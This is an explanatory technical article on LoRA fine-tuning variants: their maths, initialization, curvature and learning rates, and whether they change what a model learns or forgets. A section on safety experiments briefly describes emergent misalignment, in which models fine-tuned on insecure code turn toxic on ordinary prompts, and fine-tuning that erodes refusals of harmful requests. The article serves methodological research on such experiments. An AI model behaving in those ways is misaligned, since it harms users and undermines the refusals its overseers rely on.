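# LoRA variants (PiSSA, DoRA, LoRA+, VeRA) and whether they change what a model learns, forgets and shows in safety experiments

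## LoRA, its variants, and what it means for two methods to learn the same thing

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a method for fine-tuning large neural networks, such as those behind chatbots and image generators. A model is first trained on a large general dataset, which is called pretraining. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a much smaller dataset for a narrower purpose, such as solving maths problems or answering as an assistant would. LoRA leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and trains a small number of new ones beside them, which makes fine-tuning far cheaper. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method, and other researchers have since published many variants, including PiSSA, DoRA, LoRA+ and VeRA. The codebase released with the survey *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) implements more than 50 of them.

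The papers that introduced these variants mostly claim to improve on the original LoRA, and one question is whether those claims hold. AI safety researchers often use LoRA to build the models they experiment on, so they also have reason to ask whether a different variant would have changed their results. Answering either question requires knowing what LoRA does to a model and what could count as two methods learning the same thing.

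### The update that LoRA trains

A language model is a stack of layers, and most of its parameters sit in weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A layer takes in a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a weight matrix W0 and passes on the result. Full fine-tuning adjusts every number in every such table. For GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters, each fine-tuned copy takes up as much room as the original, about 350 GB. Hu and colleagues guessed that the change a model needs for a new task has a low "intrinsic rank", meaning that a few independent directions are enough to express it. LoRA builds that guess into the layer:

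h = W0x + sBAx

Here h is the layer's output. If W0 is an m × n matrix, then A is r × n and B is m × r. Multiplying by A reduces the n input numbers to r numbers, and multiplying by B expands those to m. The layer multiplies the result by s and adds it to the usual output W0x. Training changes only A and B.

The rank, r, limits how many independent directions the update sBA can have. The scale, s, is a fixed multiplier, usually alpha divided by r, where alpha is a constant that the experimenter picks. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), dividing by r keeps the best learning rate (the size of the training steps) roughly the same whatever the rank.

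At the start, A holds small random numbers and B holds only zeros, so the product sBA is zero and the model behaves exactly like the pretrained one. If both matrices started at zero, neither would ever change, because the gradient for each matrix, which sets the direction of its next step, is a product that contains the other matrix. With A random, B changes first, and A begins to change once B is no longer zero.

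After training, one can merge W0, B and A into a single matrix the same size as W0 by computing W = W0 + sBA. A merged model runs as fast as the original. The net update is the final merged weight minus the pretrained weight. For plain LoRA it equals sBA, but for several variants it does not, and this difference matters below.

A 4096 by 4096 weight matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At r = 16, A and B have 65,536 entries each, so LoRA trains 131,072 numbers, 1/128 of the full count. Hu and colleagues applied LoRA at r = 4 to only some of GPT-3's matrices and shrank the file saved for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB. Memory use during training fell from 1.2 TB to 350 GB because the optimizer no longer kept running statistics on the frozen weights.

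### Taking a matrix apart

Several variants choose their starting point with the singular value decomposition (SVD), and researchers also use it to describe where in a matrix a change has happened. The SVD writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces ordered by size. A small example:

```
| 3  1 |     | 2  2 |     |  1  -1 |
| 1  3 |  =  | 2  2 |  +  | -1   1 |
```

Each piece on the right has rank one because its second row is a multiple of its first. The first piece stretches inputs along (1, 1) by a factor of 4, and the second stretches inputs along (1, −1) by a factor of 2. These factors are the singular values, and the directions are the singular vectors. The piece with the largest singular value is the dominant component, and it is the closest rank-one match to the whole matrix. A 4096 by 4096 matrix has up to 4096 such pieces, so "dominant components" there means a group of pieces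 with the largest singular values.

### What the variants alter

In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko et al. (2026) sort the variants by whether they change initialization, architecture or optimization. He et al. use four categories: rank, optimization, initialization, and mixtures of several adapters that are activated selectively for each input. For asking whether two methods learn the same thing, it is more useful to separate the set of weights that training could reach from the path it takes through that set. Plain LoRA of rank r can reach W0 plus any matrix of rank r or less, and nothing else.

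| What the variant alters | Examples | Reachable weights, compared with LoRA of the same rank |
|---|---|---|
| Step sizes | LoRA+, rsLoRA | The same set |
| Starting point | PiSSA, MiLoRA, OLoRA, LoRA-GA | A shifted set that overlaps with LoRA's |
| Form of the update | DoRA, LoHa | A larger set that contains LoRA's |
| Which parts are trainable | VeRA | A smaller set inside LoRA's |

The step-size variants don't change which matrices training can reach. LoRA+ gives B a higher learning rate than A, which affects only how training moves, and rsLoRA changes the scale s, which a larger or smaller B can offset. Thinking Machines note that LoRA has four settings of this sort (alpha, the two learning rates, and the spread of the random numbers in A), and that two are redundant under Adam, the usual optimizer. For example, doubling both the spread of A and its learning rate while halving alpha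 leaves the course of training unchanged. The two remaining degrees of freedom are the size of the first updates and the number of steps A needs to move well away from its starting values. LoRA+ adjusts that number of steps.

A different starting point changes the set of updates a method can reach, as well as the path training takes. These variants begin with a non-zero product sB0A0. To keep the model's behaviour unchanged at the start, they subtract that product from W0 and freeze the remainder, called the residual matrix. PiSSA builds its starting adapter from the dominant components of W0. In the small example above, PiSSA at rank one would train the piece with the four 2s and freeze the other. If the task requires raising the top-left entry from 3 to 4, LoRA at rank one can make the change exactly, because the change itself has rank one. PiSSA at rank one cannot, because it would have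 to add a trainable matrix with rows (3, 2) and (2, 2) to its frozen piece, and that matrix has rank two. PiSSA can also make changes that LoRA at the same rank cannot. If training replaces its starting piece with an unrelated one, the net update, new piece minus old, can have rank 2r. For this reason, Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, store the net updates of PiSSA and MiLoRA at rank 2r.

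Changing the form of the update usually enlarges the set of updates a method can learn. DoRA adds a separate trainable scale for each row of the matrix to a low-rank change, and rescaling the rows of W0 by different factors can alter it in every direction at once. LoHa multiplies two low-rank products entry by entry, which He and colleagues note can give an update of rank up to r². VeRA has a smaller set than LoRA at the same r because it freezes A and B at random values, shares them across layers and trains only two lists of multipliers. For the 4096 by 4096 matrix at r = 16, that leaves 4,112 trainable numbers instead of 131,072. In practice, VeRA's users give up some of this reduction to use a much higher r, and then neither method's set contains the other's.

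The reachable set often matters less than one might expect, because training may not run long enough for its limits to have an effect. Thinking Machines trained Llama and Qwen models at ranks from 1 to 512 and found that low-rank runs kept pace with full fine-tuning up to a certain number of steps, later for higher ranks, and then fell behind. The path training takes can also change the result, even when the reachable set is identical. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared plain LoRA models trained with alpha fixed at 8 and with alpha set to 2r. Both settings reached equivalent accuracy on the target task, but the models with alpha at 8 forgot much more of what they had learned before, and their weight matrices contained more large singular vectors unlike any in the pretrained matrix.

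### Four senses of "what is learned"

That last case shows that "learned" can mean several different things. The most common measure is the task score, which is accuracy on held-out problems of the kind the model trained on. The second is forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before, measured on data unrelated to the new task. The third is behaviour outside the training task, such as whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Such behaviour can change without any loss of ability. The fourth is the net update, the difference between the weights before and after training.

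Two methods can perform equally well on the task they were trained for but differ in how much they worsen the model's predictions on other text, as Li and colleagues found when they compared LoRA with PiSSA. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters, on 20,000 coding examples, choosing the learning rate separately for each method and repeating each run three times. On HumanEval+, a test of short programming tasks, the methods effectively tied, with LoRA averaging 52.2% and PiSSA 52.4%. Neither improved much on the model's score of 51.2% before training. On Wikipedia text, the model's prediction error per token rose by 0.0016 after LoRA and by 0.0043 after PiSSA. Both increases are small, but PiSSA's is more than two and a half times as large as LoRA's.

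The two methods also changed the weights differently. After the same model was trained on maths with each method, LoRA scored 83.7% and PiSSA 83.2% on grade-school word problems. Li and colleagues then edited the trained matrices, restoring the pretrained singular vectors in the dominant components and keeping the trained ones elsewhere. The edit lowered the LoRA model's score by 1.0 percentage point but left the PiSSA model with almost no correct answers. The similar scores therefore depended on changes in different parts of the matrices. LoRA's result varies by model, though, and on Llama-3.1-8B the same edit lowered its score by 27 points.

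Their clearest example of behaviour outside the task comes from an image generator that they trained on 14 pictures of one cat. At the largest adapter size, the two methods reproduced the cat about equally well, with similarity scores of 67.6 for LoRA and 68.9 for PiSSA, a difference well within the spread between runs. The researchers also requested pictures unrelated to the cat and measured how far these had moved from what the untrained model would have produced. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 100 (the maximum), the change was 15.0 for LoRA and 26.1 for PiSSA. The test covered only one cat and five prompts, but the PiSSA models drifted further in all 12 matched pairs of runs across the four adapter sizes.

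Some of these gaps may not be real. In *PEFT-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of fine-tuning methods, LoRA at rank 4 and DoRA at rank 8 both scored 42.33% on maths with a Qwen model, but averaged 41.66% and 40.25% on general tests. Li and colleagues point out that the benchmark used a shared learning rate and a single run per setting, so the 1.4-point gap could be chance.

The fourth sense is the strictest. If two runs from the same pretrained model make the same net update, they produce the same model and so agree on everything else. But quite different net updates can give the same behaviour on every test anyone runs, and two runs of one method with different random seeds will also end at different weights. A difference between variants is therefore interesting only where it exceeds the difference between seeds, and for most purposes only where it shows up in one of the first three senses.

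### Why safety researchers use adapters

Safety researchers use fine-tuning in at least two kinds of experiment. One takes a model that refuses harmful requests, trains it on harmless data and checks whether it still refuses, usually by measuring the harmful response rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers. Another tries to produce emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the original finding by Betley and colleagues that models trained on code with security holes behaved in toxic ways on ordinary prompts, while models trained on secure code did not. Experiments like these need many trained models, and adapters reduce the compute needed to train each one. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a study of emergent misalignment, a training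 run took 20 to 75 minutes on a single GPU.

The choice of adapter could plausibly affect the outcome. The training data in these experiments reward a narrow task and don't directly constrain refusals or general conduct. Many different net updates fit the task equally well, and which one a run reaches depends on the adapter's starting point, form and step sizes. The effect on refusals depends on which update that is. This is an inference from how training works, and it can't be used to estimate the size of the effect.

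Some researchers have varied the adapter in safety experiments. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) tests emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a single rank-1 adapter and again with rank-32 adapters on all the target matrices, to see whether more room for the update changes the results. The rank-1 set-up also has a higher learning rate (0.00002 against 0.00001) and a higher alpha (256 against 64). With the usual division by r, its scale is 256, compared with 2 for the rank-32 set-up. If the results differed, it would be hard to say which change was responsible. Some safety findings already come from a LoRA variant. The models in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* use rsLoRA, which divides alpha by the square root of r, with rank 32 and alpha 64. Their scale is about 11, whereas plain LoRA with the same settings would have a scale of 2.

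## Starting the adapter from the pretrained weights or gradients: PiSSA, MiLoRA, OLoRA and LoRA-GA

In plain LoRA, the adapter's starting values depend on neither the pretrained weights nor the data. PiSSA, MiLoRA and OLoRA instead build the starting adapter from part of the pretrained matrix W0, and LoRA-GA builds it from a gradient computed on the fine-tuning data. During training, all four compute and update the adapter just as LoRA does, with the same number of trainable weights. Any difference from LoRA in the results must therefore come from the starting values of A and B and the frozen matrix paired with them.

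With those starting values written as B0 and A0, the residual matrix, which these methods freeze in place of W0, and the layer's output h are:

```
W_res = W0 − s·B0·A0
h     = W_res·x + s·B·A·x
```

At step zero the two products cancel.

### Three ways to cut a piece out of W0

In symbols, the SVD of W0 is σ1u1v1ᵀ + σ2u2v2ᵀ + …, with singular values σ in descending order, output directions u and input directions v. PiSSA, short for "principal singular values and singular vectors adaptation", trains the first r pieces:

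```
B0 has columns √σ1·u1, …, √σr·ur
A0 has rows    √σ1·v1ᵀ, …, √σr·vrᵀ
```

The square roots divide each singular value evenly between the two matrices. For the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) from the previous section, the rank-one B0 and A0 both have entries (√2, √2).

Meng, Wang and Zhang (2024) argue in *PiSSA* that LoRA wastes its early steps because its first gradients are small or point in random directions. They expect training the dominant components to come closer to full fine-tuning, because those are where W0 acts most strongly. In their best-known result, Mistral-7B scored 72.86% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, when trained with PiSSA, and 67.7% with LoRA at the same learning rate of 0.00002. They also found that the residual matrix loses less accuracy when stored in four bits per number, because its entries are less spread out once the largest components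 are removed.

MiLoRA uses the same formulas as PiSSA but builds the adapter from the r pieces with the smallest singular values and freezes the rest. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *MiLoRA*, reason that the dominant components hold the knowledge worth keeping, while the smallest hold noise or rarely used information that training can safely overwrite. They claim gains over LoRA of 1.6 points on commonsense questions and 2.0 on maths with LLaMA2-7B. They took their training settings from earlier work without tuning them, and Lee and colleagues note that the experiments ran plain LoRA at a scale of 2 but MiLoRA and PiSSA at a scale of 1, so the comparison with LoRA changed the scale as well as the starting weights. Nothing in MiLoRA keeps the adapter among the small components once training begins. Wang, Li and colleagues considered a constraint that would do this but chose to rely on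 the starting weights alone.

OLoRA instead uses the QR decomposition, which writes W0 as QR, where the columns of Q are perpendicular and have length one, and R has zeros below its diagonal. It sets B0 to the first r columns of Q and A0 to the first r rows of R. Büyükakyüz (2024), in *OLoRA*, expects these columns to make optimization better conditioned, meaning that the loss curves more evenly in different directions. He reports that OLoRA beat LoRA in 53 of 60 combinations of model, task and rank. His printed formulas subtract sB0A0 but add back B0A0, so they reproduce the pretrained model only when s is 1.

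Büyükakyüz also describes the columns of Q as singular vectors of W0, which in general they are not. For the small matrix above, OLoRA at rank one starts from

```
| 3  1.8 |
| 1  0.6 |
```

This piece has a singular value of about 3.69, while W0 has singular values of 4 and 2. Its first column is the first column of W0, so the first column of the frozen remainder is zero. For a matrix of any size, the adapter takes over all of the first r columns of W0, along with the parts of the other columns that lie in their span. Which components OLoRA trains therefore depends on the order in which the model stores its columns, and that order is weak evidence of which components matter.

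### The first training step

To see what a start does, compare one step of adapter training with one step of full fine-tuning. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the full weight matrix, and η the learning rate. Under plain gradient descent, full fine-tuning moves the weight by −ηG. An adapter can't do that directly, because it trains B and A instead. At s = 1 the chain rule gives a gradient of GAᵀ for B and BᵀG for A, so one step turns the product BA into

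```
(B − ηGAᵀ)(A − ηBᵀG) = BA − η(BBᵀG + GAᵀA) + η²GAᵀBᵀG
```

The last term is negligible when η is small, so to first order the weight moves by −η(BBᵀG + GAᵀA), a relation that He and colleagues use to compare LoRA with full fine-tuning. The adapter filters the gradient in a way that depends on the current values of B and A.

In plain LoRA, B is zero at the start, so only GAᵀA remains, and the first step keeps only the part of the gradient that concerns r random input directions. PiSSA and MiLoRA filter the gradient by singular direction instead. The part of G that links input direction vj to output direction ui is multiplied by σi if the adapter contains piece i, plus σj if it contains piece j. If the adapter contains neither, that part has no effect on the first step. PiSSA therefore amplifies changes that involve the strongest directions of W0, while MiLoRA lets through changes that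 involve the weakest directions and multiplies them by much smaller numbers.

A two-by-two example shows how large the difference can be. Let W0 be diagonal with entries 10 and 1, let the rank be one, and let every entry of G be 1. PiSSA starts with B0 and A0 both equal to (√10, 0), and MiLoRA starts with both equal to (0, 1). OLoRA starts with B0 equal to (1, 0) and A0 equal to (10, 0). Plain LoRA starts from a random A, which we take to be (0.6, 0.8). The table gives each first step divided by −η. "Size" is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

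| Method | Rows of the first step, gradient descent | Size, gradient descent | Size, sign-like Adam step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Plain LoRA | (0.84, 1.12), (0.84, 1.12) | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| MiLoRA | (0, 1), (1, 2) | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| PiSSA | (20, 10), (10, 0) | 24.5 | 7.7 |
| OLoRA | (101, 1), (100, 0) | 142.1 | 14.9 |

Under gradient descent, PiSSA's first step is 10 times as large as MiLoRA's, the same as the ratio of the two singular values. But most people train adapters with Adam, which divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its size. On the first step, every entry of B and A therefore moves by about η in the direction that lowers the loss, however large or small its gradient. The change in the weight still depends on the matrices that those movements multiply, which grow with the square root of the singular value, so PiSSA's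 first step is √10, or about 3.2, times as large as MiLoRA's. Adam also weakens one part of the case for PiSSA, because it largely corrects for the small early gradients that can slow gradient descent, and Meng and colleagues trained with a version of Adam.

PiSSA and OLoRA start from the same product here, a matrix with 10 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere, but OLoRA's first step under gradient descent is almost six times as large. The filter multiplies the top left entry of the gradient by 10 + 10 for PiSSA, which splits the 10 into √10 times √10, and by 1 + 100 for OLoRA, which splits it into 1 times 10. An even split always gives the smallest sum for a given product. How a method factors its starting piece can therefore matter as much as which piece it picks.

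The case leaves out most of what happens in a real run. It covers only one step, and the filter changes as B and A change. Real gradients do not fall equally on strong and weak directions, and a task whose gradient lay mostly in the weak ones would narrow the gap between PiSSA and MiLoRA. Adam's later steps depend on its running averages, and most schedules start with a tiny learning rate that grows over the first few hundred steps. Tuning the learning rate can also remove the difference in step size. If PiSSA trains at a tenth of MiLoRA's rate, their first steps under gradient descent are the same size, but they still point in different directions, because PiSSA changes the top left entry most and leaves the bottom right alone, while MiLoRA does the reverse.

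### LoRA-GA: matching the first step of full fine-tuning

In *LoRA-GA*, Wang, Yu and Li (2024) observe that LoRA converges considerably more slowly than full fine-tuning. To speed it up, they choose B0 and A0 so that the adapter's first step is as close as possible to the step full fine-tuning would take. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) states this objective as minimizing the Frobenius norm of the difference between the two steps, the measure of size used in the table above.

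The filtered gradient BBᵀG + GAᵀA is a sum of two matrices of rank r or less, so its rank is at most 2r. The best that any start can do is to reproduce the 2r largest pieces of G. LoRA-GA computes G on a sample of the training data, takes its SVD and sets

```
A0 = c · (right singular vectors 1 to r of G, as rows)
B0 = c · (left singular vectors r+1 to 2r of G, as columns)
```

where c is a scaling constant. With these values, GAᵀA equals c² times the first r pieces of G, and BBᵀG equals c² times the next r. Together they give c² times the closest rank-2r match to the gradient. If both matrices used the first r pieces, the step would contain those pieces twice and nothing else, which is why the two sets of directions are disjoint. In the two-by-two case G has only one non-zero piece, and LoRA-GA's first step is exactly c²G.

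Wang, Yu and Li report that LoRA-GA improves on LoRA by 11.52% on GSM8K with Llama 2-7B and converges two to four times as fast.

Later papers question whether the first step is the right thing to match. *LoRA-One* (2025) tested LoRA-GA on a linear problem where the ideal update was known and had exactly the adapter's rank. Trained by plain gradient descent, LoRA-GA never recovered that update, and its error on new data stayed high. This shows that a good first step does not guarantee a good final update, though the problem is far simpler than a language model and the paper proposes a competing start, which takes the top r directions of G for both matrices. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* objects that matching the first parameter updates is only a proxy for matching what the model does. *LoRA-GA²* (2026) still aligns the adapter with the gradient but estimates the gradient over several steps. In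 addition, under Adam even the first step no longer equals the rank-2r match, because Adam rescales every entry of B and A separately.

LoRA-GA is also the only one of the four methods whose initialization depends on the fine-tuning data. This matters for an experiment that trains one model on harmful examples and another on harmless ones and attributes the difference to the data. Both runs begin from the same adapter and frozen matrix with PiSSA, but from different ones with LoRA-GA, although both models behave identically at step zero. The comparison can still be valid, but part of the data's effect would then come through the initialization.

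### Random A, random B, or both

Initialization can affect training even when it uses no information from the pretrained weights or gradients. LoRA normally draws A at random and sets B to zero, but the reverse also makes their product zero. Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024), in *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics*, found that random A with zero B does better on average. They suggest that it tolerates larger learning rates before the model's outputs become unstable.

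The first-step formula makes this plausible. Random entries are usually given a variance of one over the number of inputs, which is n for A and r for B. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 16, a typical random entry is therefore about 1/64 in A and 1/4 in B. Adam's first step moves each entry of the zero matrix by about η, and the weight change is that movement multiplied by the random matrix, so each weight changes about 16 times as much when B is the random matrix.

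Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Zero Initialization*, turn this into a scaling law by letting the model's width n grow without limit. For Adam, they find that random A gives stable and efficient training when the learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With random B, training is stable only if the learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Their analysis assumes a single adapter layer and a single training example, and it ignores constant factors, so it can't supply an actual learning rate. The result is also specific to Adam, since neither choice satisfies their conditions under plain gradient descent.

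They then propose starting both matrices at random non-zero values, arguing that this should reduce the harm from a learning rate that is too low. Training A changes the layer's output only through B. If B started at zero, its values come entirely from earlier training steps and are roughly proportional to the learning rate, so the contribution from training A is roughly proportional to the learning rate squared. Halving the rate then cuts that contribution to about a quarter, compared with about half if B started well away from zero.

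The benefit is modest in Lee and colleagues' learning-rate sweep, which trained the small model Gemma-3-1B on maths. With 16 examples per training step, the double random start scored 0.8 to 1.3 points above plain LoRA at three of the four lowest learning rates and tied with it at the fourth. With 64 or 128 examples per step, the two scored within half a point of each other at all four rates.

With both matrices non-zero, the product B0A0 is just noise. It can be subtracted through a residual matrix, as in the other methods, but Li, Luo and colleagues argue that this is unnecessary. They left the noise in and found no loss of accuracy on the fine-tuning task over a broad range of variances, since training corrected for it. But task accuracy is a narrow test. Training favors repairing any damage the noise does to the task, but there is no comparable pressure to repair damage to abilities or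 refusals that the training data don't cover. Subtracting the noise is therefore the more cautious choice for a safety experiment that compares a model before and after fine-tuning.

### The net update can have rank 2r

The residual matrix affects the end of training as well as its beginning. The final merged weight is W_res + sBA, and subtracting W0 gives the net update:

```
W − W0 = s(BA − B0A0) = s · [ B  −B0 ] · | A  |

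| A0 |
```

The right-hand side places B and −B0 side by side and stacks A on top of A0. The inner dimension of the product is 2r, so the net update can have rank up to 2r, although training adjusts no more parameters than in LoRA. In plain LoRA, B0 is zero, so the limit is r.

Even with the extra rank, PiSSA can miss a rank-one change that plain LoRA makes exactly, as the previous section showed. MiLoRA misses different changes. In the diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 1, it can raise the bottom right entry from 1 to 2 and change nothing else, because it trains the component that contains only that entry. PiSSA freezes that component and trains a rank-one matrix that starts with 10 in the top left. To add 1 in the bottom right while keeping the 10, that matrix needs two off-diagonal entries whose product is 10, so the off-diagonal entries of the weight change too. The same constraint explains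 the zero in the bottom right of PiSSA's first step. To first order, the adapter cannot change that entry at the start, and later it can change it only along with other entries.

The starting values of A and B also determine how many independent directions the weight can change in at first. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 16, plain LoRA starts with 65,536 directions, one for each entry of B, because changes to A have no effect while B is zero. An adapter whose two matrices both start with full rank 16 has 130,816. Plain LoRA gains the missing directions as soon as B has moved away from zero, though its steps in them are small at first.

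An adapter file from any of these methods that contains only B and A works correctly only with the residual matrix it was trained on. Adding it to the original W0 counts the starting product twice. A later section covers how this mistake affects safety results.

### Curvature and the learning rate

The filter makes some methods take much larger steps than others at the same learning rate. Lee and colleagues analyze the same problem using the curvature of the loss. Suppose the loss depends on one parameter θ as λθ²/2, where λ is the curvature. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ. A learning rate of 1/λ reaches the minimum in one step, and any rate above 2/λ makes θ grow without limit. With many parameters, the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, takes the place of λ. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss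 curves most, which limits how large the learning rate can be. A start with a larger top eigenvalue should therefore need a smaller learning rate.

The starting values affect this curvature because training updates B and A, not W itself. A small change to B changes the weight by that change times A0, so a large A0 makes the loss more sensitive to B. In an idealized case where the loss curves equally in every direction of W, and ignoring a term that depends on the gradient, the top eigenvalue is proportional to the largest squared singular value of B0 plus that of A0. In the two-by-two example, this sum is 1 for plain LoRA, 2 for MiLoRA, 20 for PiSSA and 101 for OLoRA.

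Lee and colleagues measured the actual values on Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter language model, using 500 maths examples and rank-128 adapters. They estimated the top eigenvalue separately for each layer's query matrix, which is part of the attention mechanism. The table lists these values alongside the best learning rates from their maths runs.

| Start | Curvature compared with LoRA | Top eigenvalue, layer 20 | Top eigenvalue, layer 26 | Best learning rate compared with LoRA |
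|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 1 | 4.7 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Both random | about 2× | 8.5 | 0.7 | 1.8× lower |
| MiLoRA | about 2× | 8.3 | 0.7 | 3.2× lower |
| PiSSA | about 10× | 53.8 | 2.3 | 10× lower |
| OLoRA | up to 100× | 297.3 | 12.3 | 18.2× lower |
| LoRA-GA | up to 100× | 264.7 | 17.9 | 18.2× lower |

The order agrees with the theory, and for the methods that start from W0 it also agrees with the two-by-two case. Neighbouring learning rates in the search differed by a factor of about 1.8, so the gap between MiLoRA and the double random start is only one step and means little. The high values for OLoRA, with a hundredfold rise in the largest curvature, are some evidence against Büyükakyüz's hope for a better-conditioned start. However, conditioning also depends on the smallest curvatures, which Lee and colleagues did not report.

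The account predicts the size of the best learning rate less well. If the best rate were inversely proportional to the top eigenvalue, OLoRA and LoRA-GA would need rates close to 100 times lower than LoRA's, but they needed rates only about 18 times lower. On Gemma-3-1B and Llama-2-7B, PiSSA again had much higher curvature than LoRA, yet its best rate was only 1.8 to 2 times lower. The top eigenvalue also varies more between layers than between most of the methods. Plain LoRA's top eigenvalue is more than 20 times as large in layer 20 as in layer 26, although both layers train at the same learning rate.

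Some of this looseness is to be expected from how Lee and colleagues took the measurements. They computed the Hessian only at the starting point, but curvature changes as B and A change. They also treated each layer's adapter separately, which ignores how a change in one layer alters the effect of a change in another. The bounds of 1/λ and 2/λ apply to plain gradient descent, but the runs used a version of Adam, which rescales each parameter's step and so changes the effective curvature.

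One of their own results conflicts with the curvature explanation. At a learning rate of about 0.0011 on Llama-2-7B, PiSSA still scored 27.83% on maths and 26.90% on code, while each of the other methods fell to nearly zero on at least one of the two. If high starting curvature made training diverge, PiSSA should have failed first. Starting curvature may help explain which learning rate works best for a method without explaining the rate at which training breaks down.

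Büyükakyüz reports the opposite for OLoRA, saying that it generally did better at higher learning rates than LoRA. He gives no learning-rate sweep to support this, and his comparison used a rate of 0.0003 for both methods. Lee and colleagues tried up to 16 learning rates per method and repeated the Qwen and Gemma runs three times, so their finding deserves more weight. An experimenter who switches from LoRA to OLoRA or LoRA-GA but keeps a learning rate that suits LoRA is probably training far above the new method's best rate, and that alone could cause any change in the model's behaviour.

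## Changing the form of the update or its step sizes: DoRA, LoRA+, rsLoRA and VeRA

DoRA adds trainable numbers to LoRA's formula, and VeRA freezes most of the numbers that LoRA trains. LoRA+ and rsLoRA change only the step sizes, and under Adam, both have almost the same effect as raising alpha.

### DoRA: a trainable length for each column

A column of a weight matrix is a list of numbers, so one can treat it as an arrow with a length and a direction. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DoRA*, short for "weight-decomposed low-rank adaptation", give each column a trainable length, called its magnitude, and use LoRA's two matrices to change its direction. With μj for the magnitude of column j, the layer's weight W is:

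```
V             = W0 + s·B·A
column j of W = μj · (column j of V) / (length of column j of V)
```

At the start of training, B is zero and each μj equals the length of column j of W0, so W equals W0. DoRA can represent every weight matrix that LoRA can at the same rank, because setting each μj to the length of column j of V cancels the division.

It can also reach updates that no low-rank matrix can express. In the small matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), both columns have length √10. Suppose training leaves BA at zero, raises the first magnitude by 10% and lowers the second by 10%. The net update is then

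```
| 0.3  -0.1 |
| 0.1  -0.3 |
```

Neither row is a multiple of the other, so this matrix has rank two, and plain LoRA at rank one can't produce it. In general, let D be the diagonal matrix whose entries are μj divided by the length of column j of V. The net update is

```
W − W0 = W0·(D − I) + s·B·A·D
```

where I is the identity matrix. The last term has rank r at most. The first rescales every column of W0, and if W0 has full rank, so does this term whenever no entry of D equals exactly 1. The magnitudes don't even have to move for this to happen. If B and A change a column's length, the division changes it back, which also rescales that column of W0.

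A high-rank change can still be small. If every column's scale changes by 1%, the first term has full rank but is only 1% as large as W0. The extra freedom is also limited, since a 4096 by 4096 matrix gains only 4,096 trainable numbers. Anyone studying where DoRA changed a matrix needs the merged weight minus W0, because the product sBA alone leaves out the rescaling.

### Columns or rows

Descriptions of DoRA differ on whether its magnitudes apply to the columns or the rows of the weight matrix. Liu and colleagues use the length of each column, so a d × k matrix has a magnitude vector with k entries. As in LoRA, they write the layer with the matrix multiplying the input from the left, so each column holds the weights that connect one input number to all the outputs. On this reading, DoRA has one magnitude per input. *BiDoRA* (2024), which trains magnitudes and directions in two separate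 optimization problems, gives the vector the same shape. *BoRA* (2024) also describes DoRA's magnitudes as acting only on columns, and adds a second set for the rows.

*CrossVLA* (2026), a study of models that control robots, instead uses one magnitude per output channel, which corresponds to a row, but calls the length "column-wise". The matrices in its parameter count are 4096 by 4096, so the number of magnitudes is the same either way and the mismatch wouldn't affect the count.

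Some of the confusion probably comes from notation. In papers that write a layer as xW rather than Wx, the columns of W correspond to outputs, while the PyTorch library stores a layer's weights with outputs as rows. Liu and colleagues' project page tells users of Hugging Face's PEFT library to turn DoRA on with `use_dora=True`, which doesn't indicate the axis. The total number of trainable parameters may not indicate it either. In LLaMA-7B, for instance, Liu and colleagues adapted one matrix that expands 4,096 inputs to 11,008 outputs and another that does the reverse, so the two together have the same number of magnitudes whichever axis is used. A saved adapter for the expanding matrix alone does show the axis, because it contains 4,096 magnitudes if the code works by columns and 11,008 if it works by rows.

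Both versions give a net update of full rank, and both can produce any update that plain LoRA can. By changing a single number, the column version can reduce one input's effect on every output, while the row version can reduce one output. Two experiments that report using DoRA may therefore have used different methods. *MAP* (2025) objects to splitting a matrix's direction column by column, which it says has no clear grounding in matrix theory.

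### Whether DoRA learns more like full fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues designed DoRA after comparing LoRA with full fine-tuning on VL-BART, a model that answers questions about images and writes captions. They trained it on four image-and-text tasks and analyzed four checkpoints from each training run. For each layer's query matrix, they computed the columns' average change in length, ΔM, and average change in direction, ΔD, measured as one minus the cosine of the angle between the old and new columns. Across layers and checkpoints, the correlation between ΔM and ΔD was −0.62 for full fine-tuning, +0.83 for LoRA and −0.31 for DoRA.

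The DoRA paper infers that full fine-tuning can change the length of a weight matrix column a lot while barely changing its direction, or the reverse, whereas LoRA tends to change both together. The correlation between the two changes is closer to full fine-tuning's in DoRA than in LoRA. It is much less clear whether this means that DoRA learns in a similar way to full fine-tuning.

The two averages, ΔM and ΔD, leave out which way each column turned. A column can turn ten degrees one way or the opposite way and give the same ΔM and ΔD, but the effects on the layer are opposite. Two methods could therefore match on every point in this analysis and still make unrelated net updates.

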